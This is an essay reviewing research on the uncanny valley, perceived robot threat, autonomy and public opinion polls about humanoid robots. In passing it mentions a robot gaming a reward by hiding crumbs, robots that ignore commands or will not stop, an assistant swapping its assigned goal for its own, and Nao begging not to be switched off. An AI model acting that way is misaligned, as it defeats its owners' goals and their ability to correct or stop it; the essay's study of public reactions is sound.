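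*Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes a brain-scan study in which Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues compared responses to an android, the person it was modelled on and a mechanical-looking version of it. The response to the android differed from the other two. Scans like these suggest that the brain processes androids differently, but they cannot show that this difference causes the eerie feeling.

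Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed a different kind of cause in 2012. As Diel and colleagues summarise it, people find a machine uncanny if it seems to have conscious experiences, and a human uncanny if they seem to lack them. Gray and Wegner's materials included videos of an android, a written description of a supercomputer and a photograph of a man. On this account, even a robot or computer without a face can be eerie if people believe it can feel. Most people don't believe this at present, given that American adults rate current AI systems' capacity to feel below an ant's. But the account implies that a very plain robot could become unsettling if it talked convincingly about its pain.

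### Eeriness as surprise

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, combine category uncertainty and mismatch in one mathematical model. It depends on a quantity called surprise. If a viewer gave something a probability p of happening, seeing it happen carries a surprise of −ln p, so likely sights carry little surprise and unlikely ones carry a lot. The viewer has some idea of what robots and humans are usually like. On seeing a new figure, the viewer works out how probable each category now is, and the model uses those probabilities to average the surprise:

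Average surprise = P(robot | evidence) × surprise if robot + P(human | evidence) × surprise if human

Affinity is the negative of average surprise, so people like what surprises them least. In Honda and colleagues' example, a typical robot is at 0 on a scale of human likeness and a typical human is at 10. With their settings, average surprise is about 2.2 at 0, rises to 3.8 at 6 and falls to 1.5 at 10. This produces an uncanny valley simply because an in-between face is unlikely in either category.

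A simpler example, with made-up probabilities, shows what happens when a face suggests one category and a movement suggests the other. Suppose a viewer expects a human to have a human face and to move smoothly, each with probability 0.9, and a robot to have a mechanical face and to move jerkily, also each with probability 0.9. Before looking, the viewer thinks robot and human are equally likely. If face and movement are separate clues, their probabilities multiply.

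| What the viewer sees | Probability if human | Probability if robot | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, smooth movement | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Mechanical face, jerky movement | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Human face, jerky movement | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Mechanical face, smooth movement | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 2.41 |

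An android's face favours "human" by nine to one, but its jerky movement favours "robot" by the same ratio. The clues cancel out, so the viewer considers human and robot equally likely, and the android causes about nine times as much surprise as an ordinary robot would.

If a sign then makes the viewer 99 percent sure that the figure is a robot, the uncertainty about category almost disappears. The surprise is still 2.41, because a human face with jerky movement is just as unlikely for a robot as for a human. This would explain how people can dislike a face they easily identify as a robot's. The full model treats human likeness as a continuous scale and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between how human the figure looks and how human its movement is.

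Honda and colleagues tested only the part of the model that deals with appearance. Thirty-three adults each looked at a picture of a robot, then at a software blend of a robot's face and a human's, and rated how familiar the blended face felt. Familiarity dipped for the in-between faces. Blurring those faces made the dip shallower, as the model predicts when viewers can't make out the details. But blurring also hides flaws in the blended images, so it would probably make the dip shallower even if the model were wrong.

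Contrary to one of the experiment's four predictions, blurring the first picture to give people a vaguer idea of what robots look like did not make them more tolerant of in-between faces. Only the model's own simulations support the claim about mismatched movement, which matters more for real robots.

### Whether the dip is general

Most of these experiments used pictures of faces, often altered ones. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 studies of real robots, with 3,556 participants in total. People met the robots or saw them in photographs or videos, and all the studies used the same standard questionnaire. Liking rose with human likeness until about three-quarters of the way up the likeness scale, then levelled off without dipping. However, hardly any of the robots looked human enough to test for a dip, and a third of the ratings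 were for the doll-sized robot Nao. Mara and colleagues concluded that their data could neither confirm nor reject Mori's main claim.

The results did not support Mori's claim that movement makes the uncanny valley more pronounced. People rated moving robots as more humanlike than still ones, but movement did not change the shape of the curve. This is a fairly weak test, because only 19 of the 131 evaluations involved robots that stayed still.

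The effect may also depend on people's age and how often they have interacted with the robot. Yamaguchi only recruited people aged 18 to 40 because Tu and colleagues had found no uncanny valley among older adults. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski and colleagues (2015) found that repeated interactions made robots seem less eerie, whatever kind of body the robots had. Diel and colleagues mention work by Bartneck and colleagues in which people responded to androids no differently than to humans.

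Defenders of the uncanny valley can answer some of these objections. Mathur and colleagues point out that several studies that failed to find a dip used as few as three figures, all of them very humanlike. Such a study could miss the fall into the valley and record only the rise after it. Researchers also disagree about what Mori's vertical axis measures. Translators have rendered his word for it, *shinwakan*, as both "familiarity" and "affinity", and Diel and colleagues counted 39 different measures of feeling across their 72 studies. A robot could easily score badly on one measure and well on another.

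The dip seems real for young adults looking at pictures of faces, but it is much less certain for older people who have lived with a humanoid robot for months.

### Robots with blank faces

Most makers of humanoids, including the makers of the G1 and Digit, have followed Mori's advice, knowingly or not. In *Why people hate humanoid robots*, Key (2026) describes NEO as deliberately falling short of realism. Its soft, neutral-coloured suit is also close to what Honda and colleagues recommend. They expect pale colours, matte surfaces and simple shapes to keep people from studying fine details.

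The uncanny valley is a dip in people's comfort with things that could nearly pass for human, so it has little to do with current household robots. It matters for androids such as Ishiguro's Geminoids, and it would matter for household robots if makers gave them skin and lifelike faces.

The dips at lower levels of human likeness are harder to dismiss. The faces that participants liked least in Mathur and colleagues' study were still more machine than human, and Kim and colleagues found their second dip at moderate human likeness. A robot with human proportions and a mechanical head might well fall in that range. But if mismatched features are the main cause, a visor should make a robot less unsettling, because there are no eyes or mouth to clash with the rest of the head. A cheap robot with cartoonish eyes on a realistic head would then be more unsettling than the G1 with its blank visor.

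Lifelike movement could bring some of the eeriness back. A machine with a blank face may now move like an athlete. In the model, this combination (the bottom row of the table) causes as much surprise as a jerky android, because the penalty for a mismatch is the same in both directions. Mori, by contrast, thought humanlike movement would increase people's affinity for plain machines. The meta-analysis of real robots supports neither view, since movement made no difference to how much people liked the robots, but few of those robots could move so athletically.

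If the model is right, this kind of eeriness should fade as people get used to agile robots. Suppose the viewer in the example has watched enough dancing humanoids to raise the probability they assign to a robot moving smoothly from 0.1 to 0.5. Their average surprise at the same smooth robot with a mechanical face then falls from 2.41 to about 1.07.

### Eeriness and fear of harm

Finding a robot creepy is different from thinking it might hurt someone. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the 2004 animated film *The Polar Express*, who can seem both likeable and uncanny. Nobody thinks he is dangerous. By contrast, the driverless forklifts that Key saw at a brewery in Adelaide could crush someone's foot, but they aren't eerie.

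Questionnaires don't separate the two feelings cleanly. In one study that Diel and colleagues cite, ratings of "uncanny" and "eerie" correlated with ratings of threat, while "strange" and "unfamiliar" correlated with anxiety. In another, fear and disgust predicted eeriness better than anxiety did. The set of questions that produced the largest effect in the meta-analysis included "threatening" but also "eerie" and "uncanny", so it can't show that people expected harm. Someone who calls a picture of an android "threatening" may have no particular danger in mind.

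The same uncertainty applies to unsettling videos of robots without human faces, such as those from Boston Dynamics. People may be reacting to the mismatch between a robot's mechanical body and its animal-like grace, or they may be worried that something so strong and fast could hurt them. A more familiar way of moving would reduce the mismatch but not the robot's ability to hurt people.

Mori suspected that eeriness is an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses and animals of other species, rather than distant ones, such as windstorms and floods. He had no evidence for this either. But if he was right, eeriness is a poor warning of misaligned AI, because people would feel it near a harmless android but not about a dangerous program in a data centre. A manufacturer could also remove the feeling by replacing the android's face with a visor, without changing the software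 or its goals.

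## When a robot feels like a threat

A robot can still feel threatening when a design feature such as a visor makes it less eerie. Psychologists who study fear of robots usually distinguish between two kinds of threat. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to people's safety, jobs or resources. "Realistic" describes what people think is at stake, so even a groundless fear of losing a job to a robot counts. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct or special. A nurse who expects a robot to replace her perceives a realistic threat. A retired nurse has no job to lose, but she may still perceive an identity threat if she hates the idea that a machine could comfort a dying patient as well as she did.

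Both ideas come from research on prejudice between human groups, as Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. People can resent an outside group because it competes with them for jobs or resources, or because it is too similar to them and they want their own group to be distinct. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suspected that people treat robots as another outside group, so they adapted questions written about ethnic and national groups. For example, participants rated how far they agreed that robots pose "a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing" (realistic threat) or that advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness" (identity threat). Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) later applied both ideas to hotel robots in *The Effects of Perceived Identity Threat and Realistic Threat*.

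The comparison with human groups is loose. Immigrants look for work for their own reasons, but a robot is in a warehouse because a company bought it, so someone who resents the robot may really be angry with the company. The two threats also overlap. In Yogeeswaran and colleagues' experiment, people who feared more for jobs and safety tended to fear more for human uniqueness too (the scores correlated at 0.65).

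### Robots that could pass for people

If people want humans to stay distinct, the most threatening robot should be one that could pass for a person. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) compares an android to an impostor who falsely claims to belong to a group. It cites research in which gay participants thought a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the two groups.

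To test the idea on robots, they recruited 182 adults by email and Facebook and showed each person pictures of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a snake-shaped machine or a four-legged explorer used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others saw a two-legged humanoid that was obviously a machine, and the rest saw an android. Participants then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their average rating was their score for perceived damage to humans and human identity.

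Androids scored 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The gap between androids and mechanical robots was fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But even the androids scored below the neutral point of 4, so on average people disagreed that they were damaging. The smaller gap between humanoids and mechanical robots could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Most humanoids on the market look like the robots in the humanoid group.

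Ferrari and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which checks whether a third measurement can account for the difference between groups. Ratings of how human the robot looked accounted for the difference in perceived damage, but ratings of its capacity to feel did not, even though people rated androids as the most able to feel. In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They thought androids undermined the distinction between humans and machines the most, and this belief accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids.

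Here, a human appearance seemed to threaten people whether or not they saw a mind behind it. This fits poorly with the expectation that robots will make people worry about alignment, which depends on people first seeing a mind in a robot and then feeling threatened by that mind.

The damage score also combines different fears. One of its four statements was that the robot could easily "be used for evil", which is a fear of misuse. Another was that the robot "will soon control humans", which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. The other two were about the value of human existence and relations between people. An average of all four can't show whether androids made anyone more worried about control.

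In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with three groups of students (55, 60 and 67 people), mostly women aged about 19. Each student rated pictures of 12 robots. In all three groups, the blurring of the line between human and machine again accounted for the damage students expected. The third group saw new pictures in which even the mechanical robots had arms and a head. With these pictures, human appearance no longer explained why humanoids blurred the line more than mechanical robots did.

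The results for perceived mind were less consistent, with perceived agency helping to explain the blurring in some comparisons but not in others. Students who credited a robot with more agency tended to see it as more damaging, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.37. Müller and colleagues suggest that students may have struggled to imagine that a robot in a photograph had a mind. If so, people could still feel threatened by the mind they see in a robot that moves and talks.

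### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot's looks matter more when it is also better than people at something. They recruited 331 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped 20 who didn't finish or finished too quickly to have watched the video, leaving 311. Each person watched a four-minute documentary-style video of robots cleaning, driving and looking after the elderly. It included a one-minute interview with either the android Geminoid HI-2 or the small humanoid Nao. The researchers filmed the two robots to look the same size and gave them the same recorded voice.

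In the interview, the robot talked about lifting weights, playing tennis and chess, and solving problems. Some participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at these tasks, while the rest heard only that the robots could do them. The table gives the average scores.

| Robot interviewed | What viewers heard | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
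|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Nao | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Nao | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Viewers found the android and the humanoid Nao about equally threatening unless they heard that the robot could outperform humans. When they heard this, the android scored about half a standard deviation higher than Nao on realistic threat, and the gap was slightly larger on identity threat. Support for robotics research was also lower with the android, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The combination of looks and ability explained only about 2 percent of the variation in each score, so viewers differed mostly for other reasons.

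For Nao, superior ability made no significant difference to any of the scores. In a pilot study with 85 other people, viewers rated Nao and the android as about equally capable of physical and mental tasks, which suggests the result wasn't due to disbelief that a doll-sized robot could win at tennis.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people see a highly capable humanoid as a useful machine and assume that humans control it. They didn't test this, and because the experiment used only two robots, some other difference between them, such as how creepy they were, could have caused the result. If they are right, progress in robotics may not alarm the public, because the robots now improving so quickly are mostly obvious machines, and people may just see them as better machines.

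### Robots that can disregard commands

Three of the same researchers, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, then tested the assumption of control more directly in *Can we control it?* (2017). They had Americans watch a video of robots performing various tasks. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) reports that there were 176 participants, also from Mechanical Turk. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that they were not autonomous and could only follow commands.

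Participants then answered questions about realistic threats, identity threats, their attitude toward robots and their support for robotics research. The attitude questions came from the standard Negative Attitudes Towards Robots scale. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) describes the relevant part of the scale as covering how "uneasy" or "nervous" people feel about social and emotional interactions with robots.

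The group that watched supposedly autonomous robots gave more negative answers on every measure. They saw robots as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the negative attitudes and the opposition, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often more important than the threat to identity.

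This experiment is the most relevant of the three to alignment. A robot that can disregard commands might not stop when told to, which is the simplest form of losing control. The threat questions were also about robots in general, so a single video changed how people saw robots as a group. The expectation about alignment would require people to generalise further, from robots to AI.

The effect also came from what people learned about the robots, not from making them look more human. That weakens the case that a human shape is essential to the threat. A driverless car or a computer program that could ignore its users might be just as threatening.

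Several reasons count against treating the result as evidence of concern about alignment. In this experiment, "autonomous" robots could both work without human direction and disobey. A robot that needs no direction could replace more workers, so it might make people worry about jobs even if it always obeyed. The realistic-threat score covers jobs as well as safety, so it can't show which of the two abilities troubled people.

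Disobedience is also different from misalignment. The household robot that sweeps crumbs under the rug to score points has disobeyed no command, but it has learned the wrong goal. A robot that refuses a burglar's order to unlock the front door is disobedient, but it is doing what its owner would want. Someone who fears only disobedient robots could be happy with an obedient one whose training had gone wrong. To test for concern about alignment, researchers would need to tell another group of participants that the robots accept every command but sometimes pursue goals their makers didn't intend. They would also need to ask participants what they thought could go wrong.

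The measure of support for robotics research is also hard to interpret. People who oppose the research might want governments to slow the development of dangerous machines, or they might not want to pay for machines that take jobs. Cutting the research could also mean less work on making robots safe.

Finally, the researchers told participants that the robots could disregard commands. Companies are unlikely to advertise that a household robot can ignore its owner, so most people would learn this only if something went wrong.

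### Control over the machine, and who has it

Other research also suggests that control affects how threatening a machine seems. In *Stay back, clever thing!* (Stein, Liebold and Ohler, 2019), 125 people met a supposedly autonomous character in virtual reality. Their control over the situation and the strength of their belief in human uniqueness both helped to predict how threatened they felt.

People can also lose control of a robot to another person. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a study of household robots in which participants rated how much in control they would feel if the robot was fully autonomous, programmed by the user, steered remotely by a third party or steered by the user. They kept their sense of control if they had programmed the robot themselves, but not if a third party was steering it. How much robot autonomy they wanted depended on the risk of the task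 and their trust in the remote operator. An owner who feels uneasy while a 1X employee steers NEO around her kitchen has lost some control to a company. Researchers who ask only whether she feels in control could not distinguish this from a fear of the robot's own goals.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of worry about a machine's goals, though it used an invented "smart artificial assistant" rather than a robot. The assistant, called Corion, does calculations and looks up information. In one experiment, 254 American adults read one of two descriptions of it. In the version without autonomy, Corion could not turn itself on. In the autonomous version, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat. An AI system that replaces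 its assigned goal with one of its own is much closer to misalignment than a robot that can refuse an order.

People who read about the autonomous Corion, an AI system that had changed its own goal, saw robots and AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations). But they were not significantly more likely to support bans on advanced AI, whereas in the earlier robot experiment autonomy did increase opposition to research. One possible reason for the difference is that one of the questions about bans was about AI-enhanced humans, which have little to do with Corion. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

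In another experiment, 256 people read that Corion either could or could not sense and feel. Describing Corion as able to sense and feel increased perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30. Across all four of their experiments, however, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did, and that sentience had an inconsistent effect on support for bans.

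### Whether appearance, ability or autonomy matters most

None of these experiments varied appearance, ability and autonomy together, so any ranking of the three depends on comparing studies with different questions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust, describes the closest to a direct comparison, an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of a café robot. The robot looked mechanical, humanoid or like an android, and was either fully autonomous or limited to a few tasks under human supervision. People were least willing to use the android, especially when it was autonomous, and identity threat helped to explain their reluctance. Either a very human appearance or a high degree of autonomy could trigger that threat.

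Ability has the weakest effect of the three. In Yogeeswaran and colleagues' experiment, ability increased perceived threat only when the robot was an android. Incompetence can also put people off. For a doctoral dissertation, Grundke ran two online experiments, with 559 and 396 people, that showed videos of a person harming a robot and varied what viewers learned about its mental capacities. Viewers' aversion came from the robot's apparent incompetence and failure rather than from the mind it supposedly had.

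Taken at face value, the standardised differences show a larger effect for appearance than for autonomy. The difference between androids and mechanical robots was about 0.74 in Ferrari and colleagues' first study, while the difference for Corion's autonomy was 0.28. But Ferrari and colleagues compared lifelike androids with machines such as a robot snake, and people judged the specific robot they were shown. Pauketat and colleagues asked about robots and AI in general, where a single description should have less influence. For humanoids that are obviously machines, the difference in Ferrari and colleagues' study was only about 0.33 and may be due to chance.

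Autonomy probably matters most for the robots people are likely to meet in the next few years. It made robots seem more threatening even when they looked no more human, and it had a similar effect for an assistant with no body. Appearance would matter more if manufacturers started selling androids. I expect an android that acts on its own and outperforms people would be the most threatening, but nobody has tested that combination against the others.

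### Warmth and threat toward the same robot

People who find a robot threatening may also like it. Pauketat and colleagues cite Dang and Liu's finding that people have both positive and negative attitudes toward robots that seem to have minds, and their own results fit this. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful, but also more inclined to think that robots and AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment. The increase in concern for AI systems (0.33 to 0.44 standard deviations, depending on the questions) was at least as large as the increase in perceived harm. Part of the sympathy may have come from a story that every participant read, in which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

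Disobedience can also produce either sympathy or a sense of threat. When Nao begged students not to switch it off, many of them felt sorry for it or hesitated. When Złotowski and colleagues used a video to tell people that robots could disregard commands, the viewers felt threatened. The students were dealing with one small robot that said it was scared, while the viewers were thinking about robots in general, so the same person could easily have both reactions.

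Many questionnaires can't detect mixed feelings about a robot. Suppose one person rates a robot 6 out of 7 for both warmth and threat, while another rates it 1 for both. The first person has strong, conflicting feelings and the second barely cares, but both might choose the midpoint on a single scale from "creepy" to "friendly". A questionnaire that measures only threat would record the first person's fear but miss the affection.

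Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about warmth and threat separately. One common formula for ambivalence takes the average of the two ratings and subtracts the gap between them:

Ambivalence = (warmth + threat) / 2 − |warmth − threat|

The conflicted person scores 6 and the indifferent person scores 1. Someone who rates the robot 6 for warmth and 1 for threat scores −1.5, because one feeling is much stronger than the other.

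*Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. Students who read about the high-autonomy version did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings than the others, but they did feel more conflicted. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how comfortable each student was with technology in general.

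Ambivalence makes it harder to predict what people will do about robots. A woman who is fond of her household robot and slightly afraid of it might keep it but vote for a law requiring an off switch. Ambivalence also makes changes in opinion easy to miss. If robots became common and people grew both more attached to them and more afraid of them, the average score on a single attitude scale might hardly change.

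## What people say about human-like robots, and what meeting one changes

An experimenter can make a robot seem more threatening by telling people that it outperforms humans or can ignore commands. Opinion polls show how people feel about robots without such prompting. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), Gnambs and Appel analysed three rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, from March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Interviewers spoke face to face with 80,396 people in 27 countries, with a new sample each round.

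The interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner or a search-and-rescue machine. They then asked whether people viewed robots positively or negatively, whether robots were good for society, and whether robots were necessary for jobs that are too hard or dangerous for humans. Gnambs and Appel combined the answers into a score from 0 to 9. The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017.

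That is a modest drop, and the 2017 average was still on the positive side of the scale. A person with an average opinion in 2017 would have been more negative than about 58 percent of people in 2012. The description mentioned only useful jobs, which probably made people's opinions of robots more positive. But interviewers used it every time, so it shouldn't have caused the decline.

People's comfort with having a robot help them at work fell much more, from 5.09 to 4.17 on another scale from 0 to 9, and nearly all of that fall came after 2014. Over the same five years, people became slightly more comfortable with a robot operating on them (2.90 to 3.19), although most still disliked the idea. So Europeans became warier mainly of robots in the workplace, where a robot might compete with them. Opinion worsened more in Sweden and Denmark than in most countries, but it was still among the most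 favourable in 2017. It hardly changed in Italy and Portugal.

Gnambs and Appel contrast two theories of what happens as robots spread. One is that people get used to them and like them more. The other, from older research on mixed motives, is that a thing's attractions outweigh its drawbacks while it is far away, but the drawbacks matter more as it gets closer. For example, people might like the idea of having a robot helper in 2040 but have more doubts when one is about to be delivered. The European decline fits the second theory. However, apart from those who bought robot vacuum cleaners, most Europeans did not get much closer to a robot between 2012 and 2017, so news stories about automation could explain the decline just as well. The three survey rounds also came before ChatGPT and the current humanoids.

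American polls from different years are harder to compare. Gonzalez's *Robot Servants?* describes a 2018 online survey of 2,021 people by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which found that 61 percent were somewhat or very uncomfortable with robots. Only 20 percent were interested in buying a robot to clean their home, according to News4JAX's *Most Americans unwilling to let robots in their homes*. In January 2025, YouGov found that 38 percent of Americans were interested in having a robot to help with household tasks. Interest may have grown, but "buying" makes people think of the price more than "having" does, and household tasks include much more than cleaning.

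### Other people's problem

YouGov polled 1,247 American adults online, shortly after companies showed prototype household robots at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas. Interest in the robots was twice as high among people aged 18 to 34 (52 percent) as among those 55 and over (26 percent), and somewhat higher among men than women. Only 7 percent of respondents expected household robots to be common in American homes within two years, while 24 percent thought it would take more than a decade and 10 percent said it would never happen.

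Eighteen months later, Americans still thought robots would mostly affect other people. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports on a national survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy, in which people expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, but not their own. Steve Weber, a partner at Breakwater, said robotics still felt "a little bit distant" to people despite their anxiety about work.

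The Pittsburgh Robotics Network's *Americans See Promise in Robotics* found the same gap in October 2025. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether robotics and AI would do more good than harm, but only 12 percent thought AI would displace them from their own job. The network promotes robotics companies, so it has a reason to publicise reassuring numbers. However, the gap also appears in a small academic study, Radka, Layne and Cakmak's *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), in which 36 people answered a standard questionnaire that separates personal feelings about robots from views about society. The typical participant disagreed with negative statements about robots in their own life but agreed with negative statements about what robots would do to society.

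People can reasonably worry about what robots will do to society while feeling safe themselves. A dentist, for example, might expect robots to replace warehouse workers but not dentists. This limits what politicians can learn from a poll, because someone who worries about society but feels safe personally may not care enough to change their vote. If robots appear in that person's workplace, the worry could become much more urgent without any change in the poll numbers on "society".

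Capelouto expects opinion to improve once robots spread beyond pilot projects. This is the familiarity theory, which the European figures give some reason to doubt. Zornitsa Todorova, a Barclays researcher quoted in the same article, compares robots to chatbots, about which public feeling has swung between excitement and anxiety. Both theories could be right at different times if her comparison holds.

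The most negative recent figure is specifically about humanoids. *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that 78 percent of people in a new survey were negative about human-like robots, with worries that included job losses and feeling unsafe. The post gives no sample size, country or question wording, so it is unclear why this figure is so much worse than the others. People may really dislike humanoids more than other robots, or the question may have made them picture an android from a film.

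### Place, task and appearance

Most people's attitudes toward robots depend heavily on the job the robot is doing. The broadest recent evidence is a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. The research firm Vitreous World ran it in October and November 2025 for Hexagon, a measurement-technology company that also sells robots. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the adults would prefer a robot to a human for lifting and moving heavy items. For looking after children or people who are old or ill, 12 percent would choose a robot and 71 percent wanted a human.

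Aversion to robot carers is not new. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* mentions a 2013 British survey in which 67 percent of people had a generally positive view of robots, but 90 percent would have been uncomfortable with a robot caring for children or elderly parents. Different wording can soften this aversion. In YouGov's American poll, 55 percent showed interest in a robot that would support elderly care or child care. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, says most people reject being looked after by a robot but accept technology that would help them stay independent at home for longer, though the same machine could do both.

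People's comfort with robots also depends on where the robots work. In Hexagon's survey, 63 percent of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 45 percent with robots in hospitals and 39 percent with robots in classrooms. Capelouto reports that most Americans would accept robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, where customers don't see them, but only 39 percent would be comfortable with them at the self-checkout. These answers suggest that people are most tolerant of robots they will never meet, though that could change as humanoids move into theme parks and shops.

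The evidence on appearance is less consistent. Hexagon found that slightly more adults preferred machine-like robots (28 percent) than human-like ones (22 percent), while half chose neither. *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from Dubai, where participants were shown pictures. The 1,001 participants, all Dubai residents, imagined an ideal future version of the city and said whether its customer-service robots would have each of six appearances.

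| Appearance of the robot | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Clearly robotic, with a very human shape | 61.1% |
| Cartoonish | 53.3% |
| Realistic android | 50.4% |
| Clearly robotic, with a less human shape | 42.6% |
| Part android, part visible machine | 41.2% |
| Animal | 39.0% |

The most popular design was an obvious machine with a human shape, like most humanoids now on sale. Realistic androids did better than robots with a lifelike face on a visibly mechanical body, as researchers would expect if mismatched features are what unsettle people. However, people in Dubai may like robots more than people elsewhere do. About 85 percent of participants viewed robots positively, and the researchers balanced the sample between communities instead of matching it to the city's population. One of the researchers was Hiroshi Ishiguro, who built the android in the pictures.

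Hexagon and the Dubai team may also have measured different things. Someone who reads only the words "human-like robot" may imagine one with skin and staring eyes, while someone who sees a picture of a white plastic machine with two arms knows what they are accepting. If this difference affects people's answers, polls that use only words will make the public seem more hostile to current humanoids than it is.

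Radka and colleagues also used pictures in two online studies of robots that help older adults at home, with 76 participants in the United States and Britain. For each of eight tasks, participants compared an AI-generated image of a humanoid with one of a machine built only for that task. In the first study, 45 percent preferred a set of special-purpose machines overall, 37.5 percent preferred one humanoid, and the rest would have accepted either. In the second, 58 percent preferred the special-purpose machines. Participants called these machines "less intrusive" and thought humanoids were bulky.

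Preferences depended heavily on the task. In the first study, 28 of the 40 participants chose the special-purpose machine for getting up and down stairs, but 22 chose the humanoid for help with dressing, even though dressing involves much more touching. The alternatives to the humanoid may explain this. For stairs and vacuuming, they were a stairlift and a robot vacuum cleaner, which many people know and trust. For dressing, cooking and laundry, they were experimental robot arms. In the second study, the special-purpose machine came first in all five tasks where it resembled an existing product, and the humanoid came first in the three where it did not. So participants may have been choosing the familiar over the unfamiliar, and the human shape may have mattered less than the overall totals suggest.

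A humanoid in the street is a different case, because passers-by have not chosen it and get nothing from it. In Seoul, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, made versions of three street photographs with a humanoid, a small wheeled delivery robot or no robot, by day and at midnight. Twenty-five volunteers read that the humanoid patrolled for security and helped pedestrians, then compared pairs of pictures and chose the street that seemed safer.

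Despite that description, the volunteers chose the street with the humanoid over the empty street only 28 percent of the time. They chose the street with the delivery robot 59 percent of the time, so a robot's presence alone did not put them off. They chose the humanoid's street more often at night (37 percent) than by day (19 percent). Some people felt that a robot would make a dark street safer, while others worried about a malfunction or found the humanoid too unfamiliar. This supports the idea that people react differently to humanoids than to other robots. However, the humanoid was also the larger machine, and 25 people looking at edited photographs are weak evidence of how a crowd would behave.

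### Countries, and the claim about Japan

Hexagon also asked adults whether "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described how they felt when thinking about robots. *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 52 percent said it did in Britain, the highest share, and 29 percent in South Korea, the lowest. The share was 45 percent in the United States and Brazil, 44 in Germany and China, 42 in India, 39 in Switzerland and 35 in Japan.

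Hexagon concludes that people worry less where they see more robots. Readers can check this for four of the nine countries using further survey figures in Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* and Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*.

| Country | Have seen or used a robot | Feel worried |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 30% | 52% |
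| Germany | 38% | 44% |
| South Korea | 73% | 29% |
| China | 75% | 44% |

Britain and South Korea fit Hexagon's conclusion very well, but China does not. Chinese adults were about twice as likely as Germans to have seen or used a robot, but just as likely to be worried. They were also the most excited about robots' potential (81 percent), so many of them must have been both excited and worried. Sixty-three percent of them would be comfortable with a robot at home, compared with 32 percent of British adults. People who see robots every day may become keener to have them without becoming much less anxious.

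Even a perfect correlation across countries between exposure to robots and lower worry would not show that exposure reduces worry. Governments and companies may put more robots in public where people already like them. Wealth, the job market and the tone of the news also differ between countries. Hexagon also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that more robots would make people less anxious about them.

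The word "robot" is another difficulty. Hexagon defined it as a machine that carries out tasks alone or with human guidance, and told people that robots don't always look human. Yet 56 percent of British adults and 76 percent of Chinese adults considered AI chatbots to be robots, so some of the worry in the table may be about software. Hexagon argues that anxiety rises when people think about physical AI, because British adults worry about robots even though 61 percent of them have recently used AI. But people can worry about things they use, as drivers do with cars, so Hexagon would need to compare worry about robots with worry about chatbots in the same people to support its argument.

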